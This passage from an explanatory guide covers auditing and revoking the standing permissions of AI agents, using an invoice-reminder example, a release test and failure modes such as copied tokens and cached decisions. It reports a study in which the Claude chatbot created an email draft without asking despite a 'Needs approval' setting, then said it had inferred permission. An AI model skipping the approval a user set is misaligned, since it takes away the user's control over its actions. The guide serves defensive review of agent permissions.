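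| 10. Team chat connector | Finance manager, day 43, to post a weekly summary until day 180 | Posting in one channel | Day 85 | Keep |

The agent last used entries 6, 7 and 8 on day 60 or earlier, so 3 of the 10 entries have gone unused for at least 30 days.

Eight entries, 1 to 8, have no current owner because the user who approved them has moved on. Four entries, 6 to 9, have no living purpose. Three of them are in both groups, so the number with no living purpose or no current owner is

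8 + 4 − 3 = 9

or 90% of the inventory. Only the chat connector has both.

Revoking everything unused for 30 days would remove three entries but leave some of the most dangerous ones. The helper still runs every Monday, although the review it was for ended 20 days ago. The email rule is also used regularly and still permits any message to anyone.

The user approved the first three entries for one-off work, but the weekly job came to depend on them, so the firm still needs them. The new owner can replace the broad email rule with one that allows only the standard reminder, and move the email credential into the restricted sending tool. The owner can also limit the accounts token to overdue invoices. If the service offers no narrower token, a small program can enforce that limit.

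### Turning the audit into a release test

The next figure is the share of currently silent actions that would prompt on a fresh install. To calculate it, the reviewer writes a list of possible actions and submits each to two copies of the harness, one with the saved approvals from day 90 and one without. Suppose there are 40 actions on the list:

| | Prompts on a fresh install | Silent on a fresh install | Total |
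|---|---|---|---|
| Silent on day 90 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Prompts on day 90 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The ten that were always silent include drafting a reminder and adding up what a customer owes. With G₀ for the empty set of grants and G₉₀ for the set on day 90, the share is

Pr[ M(G₀, a) = ask | M(G₉₀, a) = allow ] = 15 ÷ 25 = 60%

The exposure score from Zhang and colleagues would be 15 ÷ 30 = 50%, because it divides by the number of actions that need approval on a fresh install. The audit figure divides by the number of actions the agent can now take without asking, so the owner can see what share of those actions saved approvals allow.

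The reviewer should also trace each of the 15 actions to the approval that permits it. Here, nine come from the "always allow" click for the email tool on day 3, four from the rule for looking up overdue invoices, and two from the folder access in the old session. The email rule is the obvious place to start because it permits the most actions. If the new owner narrows it to the standard reminder and revokes the folder access, the agent can do 15 of the 40 actions silently, and five of those would prompt on a fresh install, so the share falls to 33%. It doesn't need to reach zero, because an unattended job needs some standing permissions and the new owner has now agreed to these five.

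A designer can run the same comparison before each release of the harness, and an organisation can run it before installing an update:

1. Write down whether the harness should run, ask about or block each action on the list. Include some that should never run silently, such as emailing the ledger or changing a customer's address.
2. Set up two copies of the new version with the same files, company rules and test accounts. Load a copy of the real saved approvals into one of them.
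3. Send the actions straight to the permission check, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the model proposes them. If an automated reviewer makes the decision, repeat each action several times.
4. Compare the results with the expected answers and with both results from the previous version.

Both copies need working connectors. Otherwise an action may fail on the fresh copy because a credential is missing, and the reviewer could mistake the failure for a prompt.

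The release should fail if an action that must ask runs silently, or if any action has become silent without a recorded decision to allow it. The percentage can improve while protection gets worse, so it isn't enough on its own. Suppose the new version stops asking about 5 of the 15 actions even on a fresh install. The share falls from 60% to 10 ÷ 25 = 40%, although nobody has removed an approval and new users have less protection. Comparing fresh installs of the old and new versions reveals the change.

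### Whether users can take a permission back

Auditing permissions is of little use if users can't then change or revoke them. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Eight came from peer-reviewed publications, twelve from preprints and one from an open-source project without a paper. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions, so users couldn't change a permission partway through a long session.

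Two other systems adjusted their policies based on what the user allowed or refused, but the user could not prevent or reverse those adjustments. Six may be a slight undercount, because researchers might not describe an ordinary settings page in a paper about something else. Even so, researchers seem to have paid much more attention to giving permission than to withdrawing it.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. Using new accounts in clean environments, they granted each agent a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They gave the agents tasks that needed those permissions and repeated the tasks under each available setting. They then revoked the permission, tried the tasks again and checked whether the menus showed the change.

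| Product | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | It sometimes acted without a prompt under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Users couldn't revoke access to a folder in the app, and old sessions kept it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | It asked before every action that needed permission, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | It had no permission settings for its remote browser, where it opened Gmail without asking |
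| Codex | It asked by default, and users could turn on an automated reviewer, but only for all tools in a session |

In the Claude case, the user had set the tool for creating email drafts to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that it had marked the request as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They concluded that a language model was deciding when to ask. This is plausible, but the product is closed-source, so they couldn't confirm it.

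A draft the user requested does little harm, and the test doesn't show that Claude would have sent an email the same way. But the setting didn't work as its name implies, and the only stricter option was to block the tool. A reviewer who finds "Needs approval" in a settings menu should test it before recording in the inventory that the agent asks for approval.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could get permission to read or delete files in a folder. A new session started without that permission, but an older session still had it when reopened, even though a warning in the app suggested otherwise. The only permanent ways Michael and Roesner found to remove the access were using the operating system's own controls, where available, or uninstalling the app. Entry 6 in the invoice audit is a permission of this kind.

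These observations describe the products in mid-2026. The researchers reproduced the Claude result at least three times across June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A later revision of their paper, which cites pages accessed in October, keeps both findings but describes no later test and no response from Anthropic. Either behaviour may have changed since, so a reviewer should repeat the test on the current version.

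Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang found similar problems in *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026), a study of 18 commercial web agents. In Michael and Roesner's summary, these included overly coarse permissions and missing or deceptive options for revocation. Zhang and Wang also found a mismatch between what users authorised during an interaction and the broader permission that took effect in the system. A reviewer who looks only at the agent's own screen may therefore record the narrower permission and miss the broader one actually in effect.

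### Why a revoked permission can keep working

Copied tokens are a common weakness because the standard method of revoking tokens handles one at a time. Chen and Su (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, an individual IETF draft, point out that this method cannot revoke a batch of tokens or pass a revocation on to the helpers an agent has created. Until services can revoke tokens as a group, the inventory has to record which tokens belong to which job, so that a person can revoke them all.

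A cached decision is the stored result of an earlier permission check. If a harness reads its rules only when a session starts, deleting a rule from the settings may not affect sessions already open. The deletion may also have no effect on a second computer that hasn't yet received the change.

A running job may have collected its permissions before someone revoked them, and it may have emails waiting to be sent. *Delegation Rights* recommends that revocation both invalidate credentials and stop pending automated work. Even then, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes, revocation can block a second attempt at an action but leave the outcome of the first unknown. The harness should report which actions it cancelled, which went through and which have an unknown outcome.

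Backups of ordinary settings files, like the agent checkpoints discussed earlier, can bring back a rule that someone has deleted. A new laptop may load last month's settings, or a programmer may restore an old version of a project that contains the deleted rule. If the harness keeps a separate list of revoked grants, it can reject the rule when it reappears.

The reviewer should test for each of these failures separately, using test accounts and a harmless action. The reviewer should confirm that the action works before the revocation. Otherwise, if the action later fails because of a mistyped address, the revocation could appear to have worked.

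| Cause | Test | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Copied token | Copy the tokens to a second computer, revoke the connection and try them there | The refresh token fails at once, and the access token fails by its stated expiry |
| Cached decision | Leave a session open, delete the saved approval on another device, then request the action in the open session | The harness asks |
| Running job | Start a run that sends ten test emails a minute apart, and revoke permission after the third | No new email starts after the stated delay, and the harness accounts for any already on its way |
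| Helper | Start a helper, revoke the main agent's permission, then tell the helper to act | The harness or the service refuses |
| Restored backup | Back up the settings, revoke the approval and restore the backup | The approval stays revoked |
| Owner who leaves | Give a test employee a scheduled job, change their role, then turn off their sign-in | The job pauses at the change of role, and the deputy receives a notice |

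After revoking a permission, the reviewer should check whether the action still works and whether the menu still lists the permission, as Michael and Roesner did. A permission can keep working after it disappears from the menu, or it can remain listed after it stops working and confuse the next reviewer.

### When the owner moves or leaves

AuthZed, which sells authorisation software, warns that an agent running under a person's identity can suddenly lose the tools it needs when that person changes roles or leaves. If the agent sends reminders, for example, the company using it notices that they have stopped, and someone may be tempted to restore the old access in a hurry.

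The opposite failure, in which an agent keeps access it should have lost, is harder to notice. If the invoice user moves to another department, their sign-in still works because they still need it. The procedure that turns off accounts when people leave the organization won't run, so the agent will keep sending reminders under the name of someone who no longer handles invoices. Role changes therefore need the same review as departures.

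Before the user's last day in the old role, their manager should list every schedule, grant, token and helper in the user's name, then have a new owner take over each one or stop it. If the firm turns off the user's access first, it may lose the easiest way to find out what the user had set up.

Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome, while the head of security should control what the agent can reach and how quickly someone can stop it. For the invoice agent, the finance manager would decide whether customers should still receive reminders, and the security team would make sure the reminders stop if the manager decides to end them. This division seems sensible because a security team can see that a token is active but usually can't tell whether the firm still wants to send a customer reminders.

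A person who leaves may also have copies of credentials that work without signing in, such as an API key in a script at home or the token that starts a scheduled task from another program. The firm should replace any of these credentials that the person could have seen, even if the job that uses them will keep running.
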